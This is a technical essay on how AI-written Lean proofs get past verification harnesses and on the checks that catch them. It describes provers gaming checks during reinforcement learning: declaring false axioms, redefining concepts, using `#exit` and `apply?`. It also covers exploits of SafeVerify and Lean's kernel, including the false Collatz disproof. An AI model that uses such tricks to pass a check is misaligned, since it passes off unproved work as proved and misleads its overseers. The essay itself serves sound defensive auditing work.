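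The axiom report has also had faults. While debugging, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0, where `#print axioms` could report no axioms for a theorem that relied on `sorry`, although the build did show an error. A harness that required both a clean build and a clean axiom report would have caught both bugs, but either check alone would have missed one.

### Added axioms and altered surroundings

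A simpler way to pass is to declare the answer, or `False`, as an axiom. Rute recalled in Jiang's thread that an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had found an axiom of `False` that its developers had not thought to exclude.

Benchmark writers can also supply the assumption by mistake. Problem files usually end each statement with `sorry`, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this adds the unproved statement to the environment, where a prover can cite it as if it were proved. They recommend `proof_wanted` instead, which makes Lean check that a statement is well formed without adding it to the environment.

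A submission can also leave the theorem untouched and change what surrounds it. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe how this happened during reinforcement learning at the Chinese company Meituan. Their harness required that the file compile and that the target theorem keep its original wording, but the model could edit everything else. Around step 80 of training, the pass rate shot up. The team investigated and sorted the tricks it found into nine patterns, which fall into four types:

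| What the submission changes | Patterns | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | Proves a trivial theorem of the same name; uses `#exit` to stop Lean before it reaches the real one | Looking up the theorem and comparing its statement |
| The assumptions | Declares a false axiom; adds a contradictory premise as a global variable | The axiom report for the first; comparing the expanded statement for the second |
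| The meaning of the statement | Redefines a concept; gives a symbol a false local meaning; alters a definition supplied with the problem | Comparing the expanded statement and its definitions |
| Lean's normal processing | Adds macros, notation or other metaprograms; uses `unsafe` or `partial` functions to reason in a circle | Banning these features; checking in a separate process |

Changes to a theorem's meaning are the hardest to see. The team's running example is a 2025 Putnam problem about a non-empty set S of positive integers. If n is in S, then so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the task is to prove that S contains all positive integers. Suppose the problem file had defined "year" as 2025 and used that name in the theorem. A submission that redefines "year" as 15 changes the difference to 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, which is 0. Every positive integer divides 0, so S contains them all,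 and the proof takes a line or two. The theorem's text is unchanged, but the kernel received a different theorem and correctly accepted its proof.

The team's remedy was a small parser that turns the submission into a syntax tree, an outline of its grammatical structure, and compares it with the tree of the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. Then they gave 1,024 training problems to two models, one from step 100 of the original run and one from step 96 of the repaired run:

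| Proofs that pass | Original run | Repaired run |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Syntax tree also acceptable | 286 | 499 |

The repaired model was the better prover, with 49% acceptable proofs against the original model's 28%. The original had scored higher under the old checks, 98% against 69%, because they missed its cheating. Of its 999 passes, 713 (71%) failed the tree comparison.

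But the repair was incomplete. The tree comparison still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs, or 29%. Some of these may be genuine proofs that use a forbidden construction, but the counts don't show how many.

### Auditing proofs that a harness has accepted

The `apply?` trick was still possible in a later version of Lean than the one it came from. Vamshi and Yang tested a form of tree search, which splits a problem into subgoals and spends more attempts on the promising ones, with three provers on four benchmarks. Their harness ran Lean 4.15.0 and accepted a proof if it compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`. A scan of the source text can miss `apply?`, which does not contain that word, so they also ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

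Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed the audit, and only on PutnamBench, here with 659 problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Making four times as many independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. Most of the extra passes on hard problems were false. Tree search still solved more problems than independent attempts at the larger budget, 25 against 10, but the audit reduced its lead from 26 to 15.

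Three proofs in 2025 were too few to tell whether the model used the fault habitually or had stumbled on it by chance. Nineteen false passes out of 44, in another team's harness and on a later version of Lean, make a habit much more likely. Vamshi and Yang avoid blaming the search method and call themselves non-experts in Lean. The PutnamBench counts come from single runs, and the audit checked only for `sorryAx`, so it would not have detected a redefined concept.

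In Lean 4.9.0, the theorem was missing from the environment, so the harness could detect the false pass by looking it up by name. Lean 4.15.0 adds the theorem with its hidden `sorry`, so the harness must also check the list of axioms.

### When the checker relies on code it did not write

Running a program can prove some theorems, such as the claim that a particular number is prime. The tactic `decide` makes the kernel evaluate the program, which is safe but slow. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the program to machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. Trusting the result then requires trusting the compiler and everything the compiled code calls, as well as the kernel.

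People often use `native_decide` innocently. A sample proof outline by Wang and colleagues uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, a fact the kernel could easily have checked alone. None of their nine patterns covers the tactic.

A definition and its compiled version may disagree, because Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation with the attribute `implemented_by`, and nothing checks that the two match. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) demonstrates this in a few lines with a value that is true by definition but false when compiled. The kernel proves that the value is true, `native_decide` proves that it is false, and together these results prove `False`.

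The short Fermat proof that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 relied on a mismatch of this kind in Lean itself, so a ban on submitters' own implementations would not have stopped it. The compiled version of Lean's function for cutting up strings returned the whole string instead of nothing when used to extract one byte at a position astronomically far past the end of the string. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and 4.34.0-rc1 fixes it.

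The axiom report exposed that proof, but Hanson's main case, from January 2026, is more worrying because its axiom report showed nothing wrong. Hanson's file also "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, and it passed SafeVerify, a community tool built to catch such files. SafeVerify compares a compiled submission with a reference file, rechecks it with the kernel and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three.

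Hanson's file used `unsafe` code, which can bypass Lean's type system, to create an object that Lean treated as a natural number although its contents in memory did not represent one. A metaprogram put the object in a definition, labelled the definition safe and sent it directly to the kernel. The kernel's fast built-in routines for natural numbers assume that every number they receive is well formed. For this object, they gave the contradictory result that it was neither at most a certain threshold nor above it, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

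SafeVerify received the malformed object because it loaded the submission as a compiled file. Lean places the contents of such a file directly in memory without validating them, so the checker used data that the submission's code had prepared. Another tool, comparator, writes a proof out as text and reads it back before checking it. The object became an ordinary number in the text, and the proof failed.

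SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours. The tool was meant to reject `unsafe` definitions, but it checked for them only after the kernel's second pass, which skips them, so it never found any. It now checks before that pass. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued that the fix blocks only one exploit, because other malformed data could cause different errors in the kernel. He had no second example, but he is probably right, since the weakness lies in loading unvalidated files, and numbers were only the easiest thing to corrupt.

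Participants disagreed about whether this was a bug in Lean. Böving thinks that everyday Lean is fast because it is designed for well-meaning users, and that hostile submissions need a separate checker. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anybody other than AI companies should care, and said he worried more that opening someone else's proof in an editor runs their code on his computer. Automated prizes are one reason for others to care. Hanson thought his file could in principle have claimed bounties on a website called TheoremMarketplace, which paid only in play money.

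### The checks in order

1. Run a patched version of Lean and record which one. This protects only against known faults, and a newer version can bring new ones, as 4.19.0 did with its axiom report. Upgrading can also break honest proofs. When a forum user moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs from 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems. Someone auditing old results may have to repair such proofs before judging them.

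2. Look up the theorem in the environment and compare its statement with a reference copy that the submission cannot edit. The comparison has to use the expanded statement and every definition behind it, since identical source text can hide a changed meaning. This check cannot detect an error in the reference copy, and it does not test the proof.

3. Print the theorem's axioms and accept only the three standard ones. If the command returns nothing, count that as a failure, because `#exit` can stop Lean before it gets there. It is also safer to run the command from outside the submission's file, where a metaprogram could change what it prints. The report misses redefined concepts, and it missed Hanson's malformed number.

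4. Ban the features that honest proofs rarely need: `unsafe`, `implemented_by`, `native_decide`, and new axioms or notation. A list of bans can only cover tricks that somebody has thought of, and a search for forbidden words is easy to get around. Bans also reject some honest work. SafeVerify's developer made the ban on `partial` optional a few hours after the fix, because people use such functions to write tactics. *ProofGate*, an audit tool that its developers ran on 635 published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, pairs a list of banned tactics with an axiom check, a search for counterexamples and a score for how well the statement matches the question.

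5. Check the proof in a process that has never run the submission's code. One process compiles the file and writes out the finished definitions and proofs as plain data. A second process reads the data, rebuilds each object from scratch and passes it to the kernel. This keeps malformed objects like Hanson's out of the checker's memory. An axiom from `native_decide` survives the transfer, so the second process has to check the axioms too. And if the kernel itself has a bug, the second process will repeat the mistake.

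## Bugs in the kernel: the false Collatz disproof and AI searches for more

In July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let it accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A disproof must show that some number never reaches 1.

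### The disproof and the fix

Ramana Kumar, who works on verified proof checkers, published the disproof in a code repository on July 25. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, says Kumar produced it with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Most of the checks on the harness would also have passed the false disproof. A public security advisory, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, explains that the flaw allows a proof of `False` that uses no axioms, so the axiom report is clean. The exploit doesn't require switching off the kernel's checks or tampering with compiled files. The release notes for the corrected version, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), add that it also works against comparator,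 the tool that writes a proof out and rechecks it in a fresh process. The bad declaration is ordinary data, so it survives the transfer, and the new process wrongly accepts it because it runs the same kernel.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. In April he had found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, by fuzzing a verified compression program (feeding it large numbers of generated inputs). He describes that search in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me.

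The reduction showed that the disproof was no evidence about the Collatz conjecture either way.

Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. VulnCheck lists every earlier version as affected, along with the first release candidate of 4.33.0, and rates the severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. The rating isn't higher partly because an attacker has to get somebody to run a metaprogram, for example by building a project. A harness that grades AI-written proofs builds every submission, so the rating is probably too low for it.

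### What the kernel failed to check

The bug was in the code for inductive types. An inductive type is a type that a user defines by listing all the ways to build its members, which Lean calls constructors. This one describes binary trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tree → Tree → Tree
```

A tree is either a leaf or a node that joins two smaller trees. Natural numbers, lists and the logical "and" are inductive types in Lean. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, the rule that permits proofs by induction and definitions by recursion on that type.

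A nested inductive type mentions itself inside another inductive type. If a node can have any number of children, the natural definition uses a list:

```
inductive Rose where
  | node : List Rose → Rose
```

Here `Rose` occurs inside `List Rose` while Lean is still in the middle of defining it. The kernel deals with this by making a special copy of the list type, just for this purpose, and using the copy in place of `List Rose`. The copy is called an auxiliary type. Written out, the result looks roughly like this:

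```
mutual
inductive Rose where
  | node : RoseList → Rose
inductive RoseList where
  | nil  : RoseList
  | cons : Rose → RoseList → RoseList
end
```

There is no nesting left, only two types that refer to each other, and the kernel already has rules for those.

Types can also have parameters. `List` has one, the type of its elements. A phantom parameter is one that appears in the type's name but in none of the data its constructors hold:

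```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labelled α label
```

A member of `Labelled Rose 7` contains only a `Rose`. The 7 is just a label. Programmers use such labels to distinguish things that would otherwise look alike, such as distances in miles from distances in kilometres.

Now suppose that the definition of `Rose` had used `Labelled Rose 7` instead of `List Rose`. The kernel makes an auxiliary type by copying the constructor. In the copy, a `LabelledRose` is built from a `Rose`, and the 7 is gone because no constructor field mentions it. The kernel checked the types only after removing the argument, so the check would have passed even if somebody had written a term that isn't a natural number in place of the 7.

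The original declaration still contained the argument when it entered the environment, and the kernel treats everything there as already checked. According to VulnCheck, the ill-typed term was a projection applied to the wrong kind of value. A projection takes one field out of a structure, as `h.left` takes the first half of a proof of "p and q". For example, one structure might have a proof of `False` as its first field, so that nobody can build a member of it, while another has the number 5 as its first field. If a kernel allows the first structure's projection to be applied to a member of the second, it accepts the number 5 as a proof of `False`. The actual construction was less direct and also had to get past the kernel's stored results of earlier checks, but it relied on the same kind of type confusion.

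The repair makes the kernel check the arguments to phantom parameters too. Arthur Adjedj raised a related case that this repair didn't cover, in which a type being defined appears with parameters other than its own in a place the kernel didn't check. A second change, released in August, rejects those declarations as well.

De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logical theory. The distinction matters for the repair, because a flaw in the theory would affect every correct implementation of it, but it makes no difference to someone misled by a false pass. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, reasonably asks why the kernel contains so much machinery for inductive types.

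### Why ordinary Lean source would have failed

The bad declaration would have produced an error if written as ordinary Lean source. The elaborator checks every argument as it translates the source, including arguments to phantom parameters, so it would have rejected the declaration before it reached the kernel. Kumar's file instead used a metaprogram to build the declaration and send it directly to the kernel.

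So a mathematician could not have hit this bug by accident, and it casts no doubt on theorems that people wrote in ordinary Lean. But it matters for submissions that nobody has read, which can contain a few lines of metaprogramming among thousands of lines of routine proof.

Some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack, which de Moura calls misguided. Lean's design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so the kernel's soundness must not depend on the elaborator refusing to build bad terms. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing a compiled file by hand or altering memory. He is right that the guarantee has to come from the kernel, but a harness can still reject metaprograms as an extra precaution, and doing so would have stopped this attack.

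Reviewers can also use the elaborator to investigate the bad declaration. If they print it as ordinary source code and compile it again, Lean reports the error that the metaprogram avoided. Trying to click on parts of the declaration in Lean's interactive editor panel also causes a failure.

### How one file passed two kernels

Nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug. It checked the arguments to phantom parameters, so it should have rejected the file. But the older nanoda had an unrelated bug. A projection in Lean records the name of the structure it applies to, and nanoda didn't verify that name.

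The file combined the two bugs. The official kernel would have ignored any argument in the phantom position, so whoever built the proof could choose one that the old nanoda would accept. They used a projection with the wrong structure name, which the old nanoda checked without detecting the error. Either kernel would have rejected the file if it had not had its own bug.

VulnCheck's advisory attributes both faults to the official kernel. De Moura's version is more convincing, because the release notes also describe an unrelated bug in nanoda, and the fix for the hole in Lean was to check the missing arguments. Lean's developers later tightened the official kernel's handling of structure names, but they list this as hardening.

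Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan's report. The fix came around July 21, about four days before Kumar published, so anyone who ran an up-to-date nanoda on the repository would have seen the check fail from the first day.

Two such bugs came to light within about a week, which looks suspicious, and de Moura gives two explanations. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that several people were likely to find bugs of this sort at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

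Both are plausible, and both could be partly true. The number of kernel bugs that people found with AI over the following weeks fits Breitner's suggestion. But a model that can search the web might well look up known faults in a checker it has to satisfy, and the nanoda report would have shown it exactly what to put in the phantom position. A log of what the model read would probably settle the question.

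### What Kumar did and what the model did

No published account says that somebody asked an AI system to work on the Collatz conjecture and it cheated. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug. Two practitioners have a bet on whether a future false proof will escape detection for longer, and one of them writes that Kumar found the bug and used it, somewhat cheekily, in launching his company. The company uses Candle, a competitor to Lean that Kumar co-wrote and that has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, so a false disproof that Lean accepts is good publicity for the company.

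The model's contribution is less clear. De Moura says only that AI assisted in producing the proof. Kumar's remark that the model might have seen the nanoda report suggests that it contributed to the part that got past nanoda. There is no public record of whether the model also found the bug in the official kernel or wrote the proof after Kumar had found the bug, or of what instructions he gave it.

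On this evidence, the case should be classed as a deliberate search for flaws, and people who cite it as an example of reward hacking claim more than the sources do.

The same practitioner also says that everyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating, and that Claude could too.

### The deliberate searches

Several people used AI systems in 2026 to look for soundness bugs on purpose.

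| When | Who searched, and with what | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| March | Tristan Stérin, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean, none in the official Lean kernel |
| July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | One soundness bug in the official Lean kernel |
| Late July | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity | Six programming mistakes in the official kernel, of which three are definite soundness bugs and one is a possible one |
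| August | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A soundness bug in how the kernel remembers equalities, with two exploits, and a further exploit of a second bug |

Mario Carneiro and others are working to verify Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. Stérin's model got more expert guidance on some systems than on others, so his counts are not a ranking of the four.

Hulin's bug concerned free variables, which are names that stand for something defined elsewhere. A finished declaration must not contain any, because their meaning would be undefined. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The Lean Language Reference downplays the bug because exploiting it requires a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program has cruder ways to cheat anyway.

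Selsam's July search came in response to the Collatz bug. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, lists each resulting fix and marks which bugs affect soundness and which also affect users of comparator. The second distinction is more useful for judging AI submissions because it separates bugs that disappear when a harness uses a clean process from those that don't. The table below also includes the two August bugs.

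| Mistake in Lean | Allows a proof of `False`? | Works against a clean process? |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin) | Yes | No |
| Unchecked phantom arguments (Kumar) | Yes | Yes |
| Free variables in other places (Selsam) | Possibly | No |
| Inconsistent universe levels in recursive definitions (Selsam) | Not as far as anyone knows | Not applicable |
| A fault in the module system (Selsam) | Yes | No |
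| Universe levels that can turn out to mean "proposition" (Selsam) | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete simplification of universe levels in inductive types (Selsam) | No | Not applicable |
| User-chosen names that clash with those of auxiliary types (Selsam) | Yes | No |
| Remembered equalities (Selsam, August) | Yes | Yes |
| A type that the kernel fails to recognise as a proposition (August) | Yes | Yes |

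That makes seven definite soundness bugs fixed between July 22 and August 21, four of which persist in a clean process. Nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam found in July. De Moura notes that all of these, like the Collatz bug, are reachable only through metaprogramming.

### The two August bugs

Both August bugs appear in the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), for the version released on August 21. Three days later, de Moura published a second postmortem, which, judging by its web address, is about a kernel soundness bug hunt.

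The bug that Selsam reported came from the way the kernel stored equalities to avoid repeating work. While checking a proof, the kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its procedure is conservative and sometimes fails to recognise an equality, so it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel put expressions in the same group once it had confirmed they were equal. After it confirmed the first two equalities, a, b and c were all in one group, so it accepted that a equals c. Whether it accepted an equality could therefore depend on which comparisons it had already made.

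This was dangerous, even though a and c should be equal, because the kernel goes through an inductive type twice when it generates the recursor. One pass produces the recursor's type, which specifies its inputs, and the other produces the rule for computing with it. *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the Lean developers' test case for this bug, shows how an attacker can make the passes disagree. The kernel consulted its groups only if two expressions had the same hash, a short number computed from each expression for quick comparison. The exploit used constants and padding chosen so that the hashes matched in the first pass and differed in the second.

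In the first pass, one piece of the new type counted as recursive, so the recursor's type required a step with four inputs, including an induction hypothesis. In the second pass, the same piece didn't count as recursive, so the rule supplied only three inputs, and the next argument took the induction hypothesis's place. The exploit used this mismatch to produce a proposition that computes to the type with the two members "true" and "false". Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so "true" equals "false", a contradiction.

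An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug. Nanoda rejected both because it builds recursors independently. The official kernel was vulnerable in at least versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. It rebuilt the same broken recursor when it read the proof from an exported file. The fix replaces the groups with a plain record of each pair of expressions compared.

The other August bug also involves the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. For example, one proof of "there is a number greater than 2" might use 3 and another might use 5. Lean treats these as the same proof, so if anyone could extract the number, 3 would equal 5. The kernel has a guard against this, which applies when a value is a proof of a proposition.

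To decide whether a term was a proposition, the kernel worked out its type, simplified that type and checked whether the result was literally `Prop`. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the term as a non-proposition and skipped the guard, when it should have rejected the term as malformed. An attacker could then derive `False`.

Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. This is worse than the Collatz case because a single mistake was enough for both kernels, whereas the Collatz proof needed two unrelated bugs. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean is not affected by this mistake, but it does have the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel.

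The release notes do not name the person who found this second bug, but they credit Selsam with submitting one exploit for it, which OpenAI's internal models generated. According to the notes, the first fix missed a copy of the same faulty test in the code for inductive types.

### Faults underneath the kernel

Two more repairs in the August release concern software that the kernel runs on. For each object in memory, Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to it and frees the object when the count reaches zero. With at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow the counter. Lean could then free an object that was still in use and put something else in its place. An attacker could build on this to prove `False`. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

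The other concerns GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can give Lean wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Lean now requires the newer version. By default, it also rejects any number that would take more than 128 MB to store, which keeps its calculations within the range that GMP's users regularly work in.

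Neither fault was an error in Lean's rules of logic, and reading the kernel's code would not have revealed the one in GMP. The string fault that Trail of Bits published in September was also outside the kernel. Searching the kernel's source code therefore covers only part of what a pass depends on.

De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the summer showed AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. As part of the developers' response, Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel. The response also includes a variant of that kernel that stops with an error when memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

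### What the counts say about the bugs that remain

A search that finds no bugs is weak evidence that none exist. Stérin's search in March found none in the official Lean kernel, but VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to the Collatz bug. If that listing is right, the bug was there at the time and the search missed it. Selsam's July search also missed the bug in remembered equalities, which was already present in 4.28.0.

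Some arithmetic shows how little a zero can mean. Suppose that a kernel contains k bugs and that a search finds each of them with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that it finds none is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

If the kernel has seven bugs and a search has a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds none is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If d, the chance of finding each bug, were 50% instead, the chance of finding none would be below 1%, and a clean result would be good evidence against seven bugs. The value of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on d, which nobody has measured for any of these searches.

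One could estimate how reliably a search finds kernel bugs by planting known bugs in a copy of the kernel and counting how many the search finds. The bugs from July and August would be suitable, as long as the model has not read about them.

Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, needs two separate searches of the same version. Suppose the first search finds six bugs and the second finds five, with three in common. The second search found three of the first one's six, so it seems to find about half of the bugs, and its five finds suggest a total of about ten. The two searches together found eight different bugs, so about two remain. This estimate tends to be too low, because some bugs are easier to find than others and both searches will find the easy ones. The method can't be used on the searches of 2026, because Lean's developers repaired each batch of bugs within days, before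 the next search could find the same ones.

The counts also measure different things. Stérin's are of proofs of `False`, while de Moura's July list is of programming mistakes. Some of those mistakes do no harm, so six mistakes in Lean don't mean six ways to prove `False`. OpenAI's agent got two exploits out of one bug, so seven proofs of `False` in Rocq may come from fewer than seven mistakes. For the same reasons, the March figures don't show that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's.

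The Collatz bug, the clash of names, the remembered equalities and the overlooked copy of the proposition test all involve inductive types. This is the most intricate part of the kernel, and the effort to verify lean4lean had not yet covered it when the Collatz bug came out. De Moura expects that completing that part of the verification would have exposed the bug. Some of the clustering may only reflect where people looked after the Collatz bug, but inductive types are still a sensible place to look next.

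Removing seven bugs made Lean's kernel better, so their discovery is not a sign that Lean became less reliable over the summer. But the next bug is now easier to find, both for people who report bugs and for people, or models in training, that would exploit them.

### What to do about passes from before the fixes

Once the developers repair the kernel, it will reject a saved false proof that it used to accept. An AI-written proof that only the official kernel checked before August 21, 2026 is therefore worth rechecking with Lean 4.33.1 or later and with a current version of nanoda. The nanoda version needs recording as well as Lean's, because a copy just a few days out of date accepted the Collatz file.

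This can be less work than upgrading the original project, where renamed library theorems would break valid proofs. The test file for the remembered equalities came from Lean 4.29.1, and the current official kernel reads and rejects it. A reviewer who kept the exported proof may therefore be able to recheck it without changing the source.

When a proof concerns a famous problem, it is also worth searching the source for code that sends declarations straight to the kernel, which a result in number theory rarely has a reason to do. If there is any, the reviewer can print those declarations as ordinary Lean and recompile them. Lean's printed output sometimes fails to compile even when nothing is wrong with the declaration, so an error only means that the declaration needs a closer look. The decisive test, Gopinathan's, is to delete everything about the famous problem and check whether the remaining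 code still proves `False`.

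## Rechecking a proof with independent and verified kernels

Most of the soundness bugs found in Lean's official kernel in the summer of 2026 were absent from nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. A reviewer can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof from the Lean session that produced it and checking it with several kernels. Lean's developers offer two tools for this: Comparator for proofs submitted by someone else, and the command `lake check` for one's own project.

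### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO wrote comparator for AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. The reviewer writes a file called `Challenge.lean`, which states the theorem and leaves out the proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := sorry
```

The submitter sends `Solution.lean`, which repeats the theorem and proves it. A settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

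1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, where code can read the disk but write almost nowhere, and exports the result as text.
2. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way. This is the only stage at which the submitter's own code runs.
3. It compares the theorem in the two exports, along with every definition the statement uses. It also compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially. A submission that redefined "year" as 15 would fail here.
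4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the settings don't allow.
5. It passes the solution's declarations to the official kernel. If the reviewer has switched nanoda on, nanoda checks them too.

The kernel runs inside comparator's own process, which is safe because that process has only read text and has never run the submitter's code. At worst, the text could exploit a bug in the kernel, which it could do in any other process too.

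A success means that the theorem matches the challenge, uses only the allowed axioms and has a proof that the kernel accepts. For this to hold, the reviewer has to control the challenge file, everything it imports and the build settings, and must not have compiled the solution on that machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have rewritten the challenge. The sandbox also has to work, and the kernel has to be correct. If nanoda is switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sample settings leave it off. The public website comparator.live has run nanoda by default since the Collatz bug, and de Moura writes that the developers now track it daily.

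Comparator is less reliable when a challenge asks the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. The documentation gives an example much like this one:

```
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so `answer` should be `True` or `False`. A solver can instead define `answer` as `RiemannHypothesis` and pass every check by proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. For such challenges, a person or another program also has to inspect the definition of `answer`.

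Benchmarks can build on the same separation of files. In lean-eval, a benchmark in Lean's package registry, solvers write in a `Submission` file, and a separate file that they are not supposed to edit connects their theorem to the challenge. Proofs may use certain additional libraries, but problem statements may not import them, so reviewers have less code to read when they check the definitions behind a statement.

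### What an export contains

An export is a long list of lines in JSON, a plain text format for data, unlike the compiled file that carried Hanson's malformed number into SafeVerify. The lines assign numbers to names, expressions and declarations, and refer to each other by these numbers. Any program that can read text can rebuild the proof from the lines, so developers can write a checker in any language.

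The input format matters when comparing checkers. In a January thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Jason Rute asked what input a set of competing kernels received, because some formats are easier to attack than others. He also pointed out that lean4checker, which had failed to detect that DeepSeek's theorems were absent, doesn't check axioms either.

A plain-text export isn't automatically trustworthy either. It records some facts that a kernel could derive, such as the rules for computing with a recursor. A kernel that copies these from the file relies on the submitter having written them correctly. Kiota, a newer kernel written in Rust, derives them from the type's definition instead, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

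### Rechecking a whole project with `lake check`

Lean 4.35, which de Moura described in October 2026, added `lake check`. The command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, using a program that contains little besides the official kernel. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two verified kernels (con-leche and con-ron), and the variant of the official kernel that stops when memory becomes corrupted.

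As de Moura describes it, the command doesn't compare the theorems with a trusted statement, so it suits authors checking their own work. A reviewer of an AI system's submission still has to compare the statement, using comparator or some other method, because all the kernels will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Developers have written many kernels besides those that ship with Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs them on the same tests and ranks them. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. They were written in languages including Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

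The main tests are 97 invalid proofs, which a kernel should reject, and 150 valid ones. Another 30 tests are corner cases where either answer is acceptable. The ranking orders kernels by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, then by speed. A kernel may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and this doesn't count as an error. A harness should record these declines separately from passes.

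Some of the invalid proofs come from real exploits. One uses the same flaw in remembered equalities as the recursor exploit from August, but differently. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* explains that the proof gets the kernel to treat a structure as a proposition at one point and not at another. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so the kernel equates two members of the structure that contain different data, one "true" and one "false". The proof then extracts the data and derives a contradiction. The official kernel now rejects the proof, as nanoda does.

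In the November results, 27 of the 36 entries accept none of the invalid proofs, although a few decline many of them. The other nine accept between one and six. One of these, vow-lean-kernel, is written in a programming language designed for AI agents. It accepts two invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

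A perfect score mainly shows that a kernel's developers have dealt with known problems, because anyone can download most of the tests and fix a kernel until it rejects them all. The current official kernel also has a perfect score, but it accepted the Collatz disproof in July.

### How much a second kernel adds

Suppose each of two kernels accepts one in a thousand of the invalid proofs that arise by accident. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a million of these proofs, because 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

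Shared code breaks this quickly. Let ε be each kernel's failure rate and s the fraction of failures that come from a cause common to both. The chance that both fail is then roughly

sε + ((1 − s)ε)².

If ε is 0.001 and the two kernels share a tenth of their failures, the probability that both fail is about 0.0001. That is a hundred times the 0.000001 given by the simple product.

Lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from that kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Using a different programming language protects against some memory errors, but not against mistakes in a copied algorithm.

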